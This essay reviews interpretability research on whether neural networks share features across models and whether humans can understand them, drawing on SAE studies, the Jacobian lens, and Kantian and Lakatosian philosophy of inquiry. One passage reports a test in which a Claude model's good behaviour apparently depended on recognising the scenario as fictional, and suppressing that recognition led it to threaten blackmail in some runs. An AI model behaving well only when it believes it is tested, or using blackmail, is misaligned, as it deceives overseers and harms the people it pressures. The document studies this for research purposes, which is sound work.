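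By contrast, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn from pairs of related observations. They prove that if each pair consists of two observations of the same scene, separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation. In their experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with two image models better than did any language model they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

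This strongly supports the possibility of convergence, but it implies that scale matters less than Huh and colleagues suggested. The networks agree because their training pairs determine which differences they ignore. Most language models instead learn by predicting the next token, which Balestriero and LeCun consider a remarkably inefficient way to reach a shared representation.

### Matching features one by one

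Testing universality more directly requires matching individual features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two language models and paired each SAE latent in one with the latent in the other whose activations were most correlated with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared keyword among their top tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10 to 30% of the pairs remained.

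They then tested whether the remaining latents had similar arrangements in the two models. They compared a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with one of Gemma 2 9B using SVCCA, a measure that allows one arrangement to be rotated and stretched to fit the other. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, although random pairing gave almost zero.

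Some groups of latents matched especially well. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA. Latents for countries also matched well in Pythia, but in two Gemma models they scored 0.39. Random pairings scored 0.17, and the difference could be due to chance.

These results show real similarity among the latents that passed the filters, but not that the models share most of their features. The models in each pair also came from the same developer and split text into the same tokens, which weakens the premise that they are independent. But SAEs trained on the same network from different random starts do not learn all the same features, so some missing matches may be due to the SAEs rather than the models.

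In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train a single list of latents for four models, which avoids having to match separate lists. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared list explained 96.6% as much variation as separate SAEs did. Its latents' activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of latents that were trained separately and then matched.

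The training may itself produce this agreement, because each model's latents have to help rebuild the other models' activations. To test this, Ognev and colleagues trained a list of latents on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. When the three original models determined which latents were active, the reconstruction of the fourth model's activations was still 94 to 96% as good as with its own SAE. The fourth model's activations therefore have a lot in common with the others', although its new decoder could use whatever direction worked best for each latent.

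*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also uses one SAE for four model families and compares the inputs that activate each latent most. Across 590 candidate latents, the median overlap between two models' sets of top inputs was 0.569 (shared inputs divided by all inputs in either set). If the sets are the same size, they share about 73% of their inputs.

Latents that respond to the same text may still do different things. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each latent matched its input and how much it affected the output, then correlated the scores across models. The average correlations were 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. The researchers conclude that the models use shared latents in only partly the same way.

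### The same method with different parts

In small networks, researchers can sometimes compare complete solutions without SAEs. *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, studies networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rotations of a square into one. The paper describes the whole family of solutions that the networks used, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family, in an arbitrary order.

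For example, two networks that learn addition modulo 113 may both add by rotating points around circles but use different frequencies. Whether they count as having learned the same features depends on whether researchers compare the method or the frequencies. The original inference works here, since the shared rotations reflect the structure of modular addition and the choice of frequencies is an accident. But researchers could separate the two only because they knew the mathematics of the task.

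### The textbook the networks share

The premise that the world best explains the agreement is the hardest to defend. Language models learn from text people wrote, and image models learn mostly from photographs people chose to take, with cameras that record the light human eyes can see. A language model and an image model may both have a feature for cars because cars exist, or because people write about and photograph them as a single kind of thing. Huh and colleagues acknowledge another shared influence, that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans.

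*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that representations can't converge on the probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on a model of the distribution, but they would still need evidence that the distribution comes from the world and not from how people habitually record the world.

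A deeper objection is that no description of the world is natural independent of an observer. Even describing the gas in Wentworth's example seems to require a choice. The gas's entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit its overall state, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists must divide the possibilities into cells to count them. Different divisions can give different large-scale descriptions. If physics doesn't fix the right description of a gas, it is unlikely to fix the right features for a network. Physicists also use different concepts at different scales, so a network trained on protein folding or the motion of galaxies might need features that have no counterpart in a network trained on photographs.

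The best reply is that an observer's choice of question doesn't determine the answer. For a fixed amount of gas, halving the size of every cell adds the same constant to the entropy of every state, so it doesn't change which states have more entropy. If someone wants to predict the pressure, the gas determines which quantities are enough. Similarly, people may decide that cars are worth photographing, but that decision doesn't make wheels tend to occur below windows.

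This reply defends the claim that shared features can track real regularities, but it doesn't show that every observer would have to care about the same ones. The weaker claim may be enough for interpretability, since many of the models researchers want to understand learn from human data. But it gives researchers less reason to expect their findings to carry over to networks trained on other kinds of data.

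### Agreement without understanding

Even if every network learned the same features, and those features reflected the world, humans might not be able to understand them. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on petals that are invisible to us. The fact that different bees detect the same patterns is good evidence that the patterns exist, but not that people can see them.

The argument for convergence would extend to humans only if people were subject to the same pressures as networks. Huh and colleagues give some evidence that networks resemble people, citing the results on colour and studies that find similarities between networks and brains. But a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and it improves by predicting details that few people have any reason to notice. The pressures that make large models more alike could therefore also lead them to features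 that people lack.

Researchers can match a latent across four models without having a clear description of it. Ognev and colleagues had an automatic system describe the latents on their shared list, then tested how clearly each description picked out the text that activated the latent in each model. Only 10.6% of the cases met their standard, rising to 21.7% when each model had its own descriptions. For SAEs trained on single models, the figure was only 4 to 10%, so sharing the latents didn't make them harder to describe. The low figures may also reflect the labelling method, and they don't show that the other latents are beyond human understanding. If a latent does correspond to an alien concept, one that humans could not come to understand, finding it in a fifth model would add evidence that the feature is real without making it easier to read.

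## Whether humans can understand what networks represent

Ognev and colleagues could not describe some latents clearly. Whether humans can understand those latents depends on what counts as understanding a feature and how researchers test for it.

### Four ways to understand a feature

Some features respond to things that people already have names for. If a latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, anyone who knows the bridge understands the label at once.

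Other features get a name only after someone looks at examples. InceptionV1 detects boundaries between coarse and fine texture, for which English has no everyday word. A person who sees a few example images can still describe these boundaries in a phrase that other people can use without seeing the images.

Some concepts have to be taught. A radiologist can tell a beginner what early pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but the beginner will keep missing it until they have practised with feedback.

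People can grasp other things only in part, or only with tools. A suitable camera can turn the ultraviolet patterns on petals into visible colours. People still can't see ultraviolet, but they can then sort flowers by these patterns and work out how bees use them.

All four could reasonably count as understanding, but they aren't equally useful. Suppose a safety team has a list of a million candidate features. If every feature has a familiar name, the team can search the list for words related to deception. If every feature takes a week to learn, one person would need about 19,000 years for all of them. If people can handle the features only with another AI system's help, they have to trust that system too. So a network could count as human-understandable in the loosest sense even if no one ever understood it.

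### How to test a label

Researchers usually test whether a feature is understandable by checking whether a description of it predicts its activations:

1. Record how strongly a latent responds to many pieces of text.
2. Show some of this text to a person or a language model, who writes a label.
3. Give only the label to a second person or model, who predicts how strongly the latent will respond to new text.
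4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

One common comparison is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p,

r = cov(a, p) / (σₐ σₚ),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

Published interpretability scores vary widely. Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAE scored close to the maximum, while few of Ognev and colleagues' latents met that team's standard. The two teams used different tests, so their figures aren't comparable, and neither figure measures how much of a network people can understand.

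A label can also score well while being wrong about most of the text that activates the latent. Suppose a latent responds to 100 out of 1,000 sentences. Ten are about suspension bridges and activate it with strength 10. The other ninety are about ski lifts, cable cars and other things that hang from cables, and activate it with strength 1. Someone who looks only at the strongest examples will label the latent "suspension bridges", which predicts a strength of 10 for the bridge sentences and 0 for the rest.

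The correlation is 0.96, although the label fails for 90% of the sentences that activate the latent. Strong activations dominate the score because correlation depends on products and squares. In a different test, a reader uses the label to sort the 100 active sentences from 100 inactive ones. The reader classifies all the inactive sentences correctly but only ten of the active ones, for an overall accuracy of 55%, barely better than chance. If the test includes only the ten sentences that activate the latent most strongly as its active examples, the same label scores 100%.

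The weak activations may matter to the network. In this example they make up 90 of the 190 units of total activation, so nearly half of the latent's activity occurs where the label is wrong. Researchers who study only top examples will miss this, as the interpretability illusion in BERT showed. A latent can also be inactive on inputs that fit its label. One Gemma latent seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on "short".

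Low scores are hard to interpret. The label's writer may have missed the pattern, or the pattern may take a paragraph to describe instead of a phrase. The latent may also be an artefact of the SAE, with nothing to understand. A concept that humans can't understand would also score low, and the test doesn't distinguish this from the other causes. When language models both write and read the labels, a high score shows that a language model can use the label, which is only indirect evidence that a person can.

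### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to describe which concepts might be beyond human understanding. C_M is the set of concepts a machine understands, and C_H is the set a human understands. If C_M lies entirely within C_H, people can immediately understand every concept the machine uses. Otherwise, the machine has some concepts that people lack, though people may be able to learn many of them with effort or a good translation or explanation. The rest are alien concepts, C_A, which matter to the network's computation but nobody can translate into human terms.

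If a model has concepts that people can't understand, what those concepts do matters more than how many there are. Suppose people know 800 of a model's 1,000 concepts, could learn another 190, and could never understand the last 10. Researchers can ignore those ten if they affect only where the model puts commas, but understanding the other 990 may not help much if the ten determine when the model follows instructions.

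The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that would rule out this kind of problem. It holds that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, or, in its weak form, most of it. It applies only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", roughly a limit on how hard they are to explain, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of this class to future work. They count something as understandable even if people need a long time, memory aids, other tools and well-designed explanations to understand it.

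Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider some version of the principle a precondition for interpretability research, but they don't argue that it is true. Needing the principle for research isn't evidence that it is true, though researchers might still adopt it as a rule of inquiry.

They do offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. A universal computer can simulate any other computer if it has the right program and enough memory. Similarly, some minds might be universal explainers, able to understand any other mind in their complexity class. If humans are universal explainers, they could understand everything in a network of that class.

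The analogy is weak on the most important point, because computational universality guarantees that people can follow a model's steps, while the principle requires an explanation they can understand. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model and arrive at its next word without learning why the model produced that word.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, since a good explanation is shorter than the observations it accounts for. They add that compression isn't enough, as a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. A compressed model can also still be too long to read. A person reading one number per second would need 93 days without a break to get through an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to a thousandth of its size. And even if a short explanation exists, the link between understanding and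 compression doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

### Image patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence that networks use features people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied these classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it.

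In one experiment, researchers slightly altered photographs until a trained classifier assigned each one to a new class, then labelled each photograph with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a second network on these pictures alone. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a human, yet the second network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It probably learned to do so from the alterations, because the visible content of the pictures didn't match the labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them.

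This experiment is strong evidence against the idea that every pattern useful to a network will be obvious to people. The patterns have no name, and people who look at examples see only a dog. But the experiment doesn't show that the patterns are beyond human understanding. People can't see them partly because they are faint, and a tool could amplify them. Someone might then find a simple description, or might find only a statistical regularity with no description shorter than the pattern itself.

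A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), suggests that the patterns are less widely useful than they first seemed. Li, Wang and colleagues tested them with other ways of training networks, such as having a network fill in hidden parts of an image, and found them much less useful than in ordinary classification. So at least some of the patterns may depend on the training method, and a network trained differently might rely on them less. This doesn't make it much easier to explain a classifier that already relies on them.

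### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Few experiments have tried to teach people a concept taken from a network. Schut and colleagues did this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They used AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself rather than from human games.

They first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated positions along its preferred line of play from positions along lines it had rejected. They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. They counted a concept as new if activations from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than activations from human games did.

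Four top grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and tried to solve new ones. All four improved. This suggests that people can learn concepts absent from human chess, at least if they are among the world's best players.

It is less clear what the players learned. They studied moves rather than descriptions, so they might have picked up the concept itself or a looser sense of the moves AlphaZero likes. They may also have improved through practice alone. Separating these explanations would require a much larger group, with some players practising on AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concept. Chess is also a favourable case because a strong program can show whether a move is good, and nothing comparable exists for most of what a language model does.

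The filter for teachability is an even bigger limitation. It removed the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, which are probably the ones people are least likely to learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but we can't infer from it what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. A useful new word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to tell people something.

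Their demonstration works in the other direction. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. People could then control the length of the model's answers by including one of the words in the prompt, and get more varied answers by including another.

Length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so these words let people give the model more precise instructions without teaching them anything new about the model. A word for an unfamiliar machine concept would let people refer to it, but they might do so without understanding it. Most people who say "quark" rely on physicists to know what it means, but for an alien concept there would be no human expert to rely on.

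The label test could show whether people had learned such a word. Researchers would teach it to them through examples, then ask them to predict which new inputs activate the feature and what strengthening it does. If people could predict both, the concept would count as learnable, even if they couldn't express it in words they already knew.

### Features tied to words

Researchers can start with words and look for the parts of a network that correspond to them, instead of looking for words to fit a feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, does this for several Claude models.

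At every position in a text, a language model keeps a vector that each layer reads and adds to. The team calculated how a small change to this vector at layer ℓ affects the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions. They averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

The method is called the Jacobian lens because this table of numbers is an averaged Jacobian. Multiplying it by the model's table for scoring possible next tokens produces one direction for each token. Shifting the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token now or later. To read the activations at any point, researchers rank the tokens by how far the activations extend along each token's direction.

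One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked highly, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

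Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any one position. The team uses the term J-space for the set of vectors that can be built from a few of them. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only 6 or 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside by an equal amount.

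The choice of measure therefore matters for Explanatory Optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" of a network's behaviour could mean most of the variance explained. By that standard, a researcher who understood everything except the J-space would understand at least 90% of the activity. But when the team removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification hardly changed.

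The readable part can also matter for safety. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. The model never did so, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly while it read the prompt. When researchers suppressed the directions for these words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its original answers alone gave no sign that its good behaviour might depend on recognising the test.

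### What lies outside the words

The J-space, a tenth of the network, contains what a model can readily put into words. People can understand plenty of things that a model doesn't put into words, so they may be able to read more than that tenth.

In one example, the team had Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of limited width. The model broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. A swap meant to turn counts in the forties into counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". The same swap changed that answer to "65". The model therefore uses the count in both tasks, but represents it in a form tied to words only when the question calls for it.

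Researchers had already explained how another Claude model keeps such a count, by tracing it to a twisting curve in the activations. This took geometry and many experiments, but people can understand the result. The team studying the J-space also found that SAE latents outside it mostly concern syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. These seem like concepts humans can understand, although the latents that researchers can describe may not be typical.

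The presence of a word also does not show that the model is using it. In one experiment, the team gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was visible in the lens during all of these tasks, but the model relied on it for only some of them, and an observer could not have told which ones just by reading the word.

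The method also misses some information. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attempt to plant hidden instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also omits how the concepts are related. At some positions, the team can't make sense of the highest-ranked words. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name or real content that they fail to recognise. Either an alien concept or a fault in the method could produce such words.

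The team doesn't claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model for harmful plans. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, the behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

Longer descriptions could cover some of what single words miss. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. They train the two models together, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. The texts read as plausible interpretations, and the researchers' own measurements suggest that they become more informative during training.

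The reward depends only on whether the second model can rebuild the vector from the text, not on whether the text is true as a human would read it. If the first model always wrote "a sad letter" for legal contracts, the second could learn to rebuild the right vector from that phrase, but a person reading it would be misled. Such descriptions need the same tests as any other label, including interventions that change the part of the vector they supposedly describe and check what happens.

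### Understanding millions of features together

Even if every feature has an accurate label, someone who has read all the labels may still not understand the network. At ten seconds per label, a million labels take about 350 eight-hour days to read. A million features also form about 500 billion pairs, and the effect of one feature can depend on another.

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean W. Ball argues more generally that networks will never be fully explainable. He compares them to markets and living things, whose order arises without a designer. He thinks such systems are usually "computationally irreducible", a term from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The only way to find out what an irreducible system will do is to carry out all of its steps. Wolfram suspects that machine learning succeeds partly because it can use irreducible processes, and that requiring networks to be understandable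 would take away much of their power.

Lacking a designer doesn't make a system inscrutable. Ball's own examples of undesigned order include crystals, whose regular structure physicists can explain well. No human designed the network that adds numbers by rotation either, and people can follow its method. Irreducibility is a better reason for pessimism, but it mainly limits exact prediction. A short summary can still be enough for many purposes, as with Wentworth's gas. Some of what a large model does may have no such summary, but we can't tell from the general argument which parts those are or how important they are. Ball himself expects people to be able to make these systems fairly predictable. His argument therefore weakens the case for the strong form of Explanatory Optimism much more than the case for the weak one.

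Ball also quotes Chris Olah's worry that most of a network's features may be too rare for anyone to find. If a feature is active once in 10 billion tokens, a sample of 500 million tokens has only about a 5% chance of containing it. Such a feature might be easy to understand, for example if it stands for a single village, but a safety team can't check it until someone finds it.

The more serious difficulty is how features combine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explanations of a network's small parts may not add up to a higher-level explanation, and that studying individual birds or traders may not explain a flock or a market. Arora and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when their explanation for the question about state capitals covered only a fraction of the neurons they had selected.

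People usually cope with complicated systems by grouping the parts and dividing the work. No engineer understands every component of an airliner, but each understands some of them and knows what to expect from the others. Interpretability researchers could do the same if a network's features form groups that affect one another in limited ways. Decomposing a network into features doesn't guarantee such groups, because a million features could each have a clear meaning and still all influence one another.

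Many questions don't require understanding the whole network. To find out why a model refused a request, researchers need to understand only the features that affected the refusal. But if they had to search every feature for signs of deception, software would do most of the work, and their conclusion would depend on labels that no person had read. If 1% of a million labels were wrong, there would be 10,000 mistakes, and a harmful feature with a harmless label would be among the hardest to catch.

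## Whether interpretability may assume order as a rule of inquiry

Researchers look for readable features in large networks, although nobody has shown that people could read most of the features that matter. One defense of this practice uses Kant's distinction between claiming that order exists and looking for it. If researchers assume readability only as a rule of inquiry, they don't have to prove it before they start.

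Philosophers have applied Kant to neural networks, but mostly to ask what kind of judgement a network makes. Schubbach (2019) uses Kant's analysis of judgement this way in *Judging Machines*. Seo (2026), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, asks whether an output of 0 from a face detector means "this image does not have a human face" or "this image has a nonhuman face", which Kant would count as different forms of judgement. *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics* (2024) is about beauty, and Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI* compares the assumptions built into a network's design to Kant's forms of space and time. No published work seems to apply the regulative principle to a network's features, so the argument below is new and critics haven't tested it.

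### The argument and its premises

1. Researchers can't find features without looking for order.
2. Looking for order doesn't commit anyone to the claim that it exists.
3. People need evidence for what they claim, but not for what they look for.
4. So the readability assumption may guide research while it is unproven.

The first premise follows from what a feature is. A curve feature groups many photographs by something they share, so looking for features means looking for similarities the network responds to. A researcher who treated every activation vector as unique would have an exact record of the network's activity but would not identify any features.

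Order as a rule of inquiry assumes less than full readability does. Researchers have to look for parts that recur, which is a modest form of decomposition. They can report only what they understand, so it makes sense to look for intelligible parts first. But they needn't suppose that only one list of features is correct, or that other networks share it. Assuming linearity is mostly a convenience, because straight directions are the easiest to search for, and the teams that found circles and curves were also looking for order.

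In practice, the tools make it harder to separate looking for order from claiming that it exists. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats activations as sums of a few straight directions, even if she doesn't believe they are. But an SAE describes any activations this way, so she can mistake her starting assumption for a result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists what SAE studies commonly assume: that the latents are the model's true features and not an arbitrary rotation of them, that they don't break down into simpler ones, and that they include everything that causally matters. It gives examples of researchers who relied on such assumptions without stating them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find recurring bottlenecks at the same step, where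 researchers infer a mechanism from what they observe inside a model. When an assumption that guided the research is treated as a finding, a regulative principle has, in Kant's terms, become constitutive without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers can guard against this by writing the assumption down.

The third premise is too generous as it stands. Searching for order takes time and money, and McLaughlin's reading of Kant implies that it would be irrational to try to sort things one believes can't be sorted. Interpretability researchers don't need proof that neural network features are ordered before they look, but they do need some reason to look. They have one, since curve detectors and the "say a capital" neurons in Llama are real finds. The assumption is justified only if the search produces enough such finds to be worth the time and money.

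Some researchers already treat decomposition this way without mentioning Kant. Rabiza's preprint on explaining deep learning systems describes decomposing a network and localising its functions as heuristics for discovery. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls a hierarchy of interacting causal mechanisms a "target-like structure" that a successful method would approximate, which is close to Kant's imaginary point.

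### Queloz on systematic thought

The nearest published use of the idea is in the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, which describes systematic thought as a regulative ideal that guides people's thinking even though they rarely achieve it in full. Queloz compares it to the assumption in natural science that nature forms a systematic unity, which guides theorists although they have no unified theory of everything. Systematic thought in his sense is explicit, consistent, coherent and comprehensive, and it rests on general principles, preferably few. These demands can conflict, because covering every case may require more principles.

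Queloz writes about the thought that AI systems express, not their features. He argues that users mainly need a system's answers to fit together. A chatbot that justifies a refusal with one principle and ignores that principle in the next conversation fails this test, even if researchers can read every feature involved. Another chatbot might pass with internals that nobody can read. His ideal therefore doesn't directly support the assumption that features are human-readable.

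Queloz does, however, discuss an inference that interpretability researchers could easily make. The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and concluded that people think in an inner language of separate symbols. Queloz accepts that thoughts have parts that people can recombine, but denies that this implies a private system of symbols in the head. Similarly, a language model might handle both sentences correctly without having separate features for John, Mary and love. Orderly behaviour is a reason to look for orderly features, but it doesn't show that they exist. The behaviour isn't always orderly either. Queloz mentions that Google's Gemini 1.5 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who her son was.

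Queloz also argues that how systematic an AI system should be depends on which system it is, what the order is for and who needs it. This applies fairly well to features. An auditor who wants to know whether a model for loan decisions uses applicants' religion may need only one well-tested feature. A biologist who hopes to learn from a protein model needs to know how its features affect one another. Queloz imagines a detector that lights up whenever something is an F, for a user who has no idea what being an F implies. The user can sort things with it but doesn't understand the result. A researcher who has only a label for a latent is in much the same position, because the label describes when the latent activates but not what the network then does.

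In a later paper that addresses features more directly, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a model gains conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions. They present these directions as a finding, so their argument needs evidence that the directions exist, and assuming them as a rule of inquiry would not be enough.

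### Merging latents, splitting them and looking for continua

Kant told inquirers to look for common kinds, for subkinds within them and for gradual transitions between neighbouring kinds. People who work with SAEs do all three. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions and found that some groups formed a circle. Researchers at Anthropic trained a larger SAE and found three latents for base64 text where a smaller SAE had one. The team that studied line breaks in Claude looked for a continuum and found that latents for overlapping ranges of character counts traced a curve.

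A network can't have exactly one base64 feature and also exactly three, so these results would conflict if each were a full description of the network. They are compatible as results of different rules of inquiry. Williams and colleagues, without using Kant, similarly think that splitting looks like an anomaly mainly to people who expect a single true list. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a list of features by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, which may differ from one project to the next.

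But the chemist in Kant's example could look for a second kind of absorbent earth and fail to find one, whereas a researcher who wants finer latents can usually get them by training a larger SAE. Finding a subdivision is therefore much weaker evidence for the researcher than it was for the chemist.

Interventions can help researchers decide whether to merge two similar features. Suppose a large SAE has one latent for letters in base64 text and another for digits. Researchers strengthen each in turn on the same inputs and compare the model's predictions. If both changes raise the probability of base64 text of any kind, researchers lose little by merging the latents. If one raises the probability of letters and the other of digits, merging them would lose a distinction that affects the model's predictions. Kant thought that people who prefer unity and people who prefer variety were arguing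 from taste, but in a network an experiment can sometimes settle the question, at least for a given range of behaviour.

Assuming order as a rule of inquiry can be useful even when the order isn't there. Gupta and colleagues searched for continua and found almost nothing between Monday and Tuesday, but they learned from the search that the model treats the days as separate states.

### A network is made, not found

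Kant thought that neither general laws nor observation could justify assuming that nature's particular laws form a system. That seems wrong for networks, because engineers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, and can measure everything that follows. Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. If researchers can find out why order forms, or train networks to have it, they may not need to assume it.

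Trained networks often do well on data they have never seen, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this is evidence of some order inside them. To do well on new data, a network has to exploit regularities in its training data, and those regularities come from the world. A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but it has no regularities to generalise from.

This argument gives researchers a reason to expect structure, though Kant thought no one could have such a reason about nature's particular laws. But structure here means only that a description shorter than the raw data exists, and people may be unable to understand that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that a model may get some answers from memory or from a collection of faulty shortcuts.

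A more direct approach is to build order into the network. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, introduced in 2025, are language models trained with most of their weights at zero. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the team, compares them with an earlier attempt to explain how GPT-2 Small identifies an indirect object, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, researchers found a circuit for this task that had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and it didn't explain the model's neurons. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

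The OpenAI team's test was also somewhat stricter. Both teams set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, as Arora and colleagues did with neurons. The earlier team averaged over sentences from the task, so the averages could still carry information about the task. The OpenAI team averaged over the model's general training text, which removes more of that information.

These results weaken the case for assuming order, since researchers can create some of it and measure how much they got. They still have to search for the readable parts, because neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are, according to the essay, much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. The sparse models are also trained from scratch. Linking one to an existing model on a narrow range of text is only a proposal in the essay. In the models that people actually use, researchers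 have to look for order that nobody deliberately put there.

So the regulative argument is more modest for networks than for nature. Kant needed an assumption that no evidence could replace, while interpretability researchers need one only until they know more about a given network. They should drop it for any part of the network where the evidence goes against it.

### When a repair protects the assumption

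Assuming order as a rule of inquiry can become an excuse to dismiss contrary evidence. When neurons turned out to respond to unrelated things, many researchers concluded that readable features exist but overlap in superposition, though they could have concluded that networks aren't readable. Someone determined to keep the assumption could respond this way to every failure, each time claiming that the order is somewhere nobody has looked.

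The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely abandon a central idea when an observation goes against it. They adjust the assumptions around it, which he thought was reasonable if the adjustment leads to new predictions and some of them come true. A prediction counts as new only if people had no reason to expect it from rival ideas or from what they already knew. He called a research programme "degenerating" if its adjustments only explain away each failure.

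Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit also deviated slightly from the theory, and he later proposed another unseen planet to explain it, which seemed as sensible at the time as his first proposal had. Nobody found that planet, and Einstein eventually explained the deviation with a new theory of gravity.

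For the readability assumption, several repairs have led to predictions that researchers could check:

| Difficulty | Repair | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond to unrelated things | Features overlap in superposition | SAEs will find directions with clear meanings | They do, but often find them in networks with random weights too |
| Neurons respond to unrelated things | Features overlap in superposition | Doubling a model's width will roughly halve part of its error | Nearly right in four model families, but a rival explanation also fits |
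| SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained | Rarer features are still missing | Larger SAEs will explain more | They do, but they would if features were curved as well |
| A latent for words starting with S ignores "short" | A more specific latent has absorbed the S | Removing the specific latent will disrupt the model's spelling of "short" | It does |

The absorption repair does best because it predicted where the missing information would be, and an intervention confirmed the prediction. The claim that rare features account for whatever SAEs leave unexplained does worst, because the result would have been the same if the claim were false. To pass the same test, it would have to predict something that the curved-feature explanation doesn't, such as which feature the next larger SAE will find.

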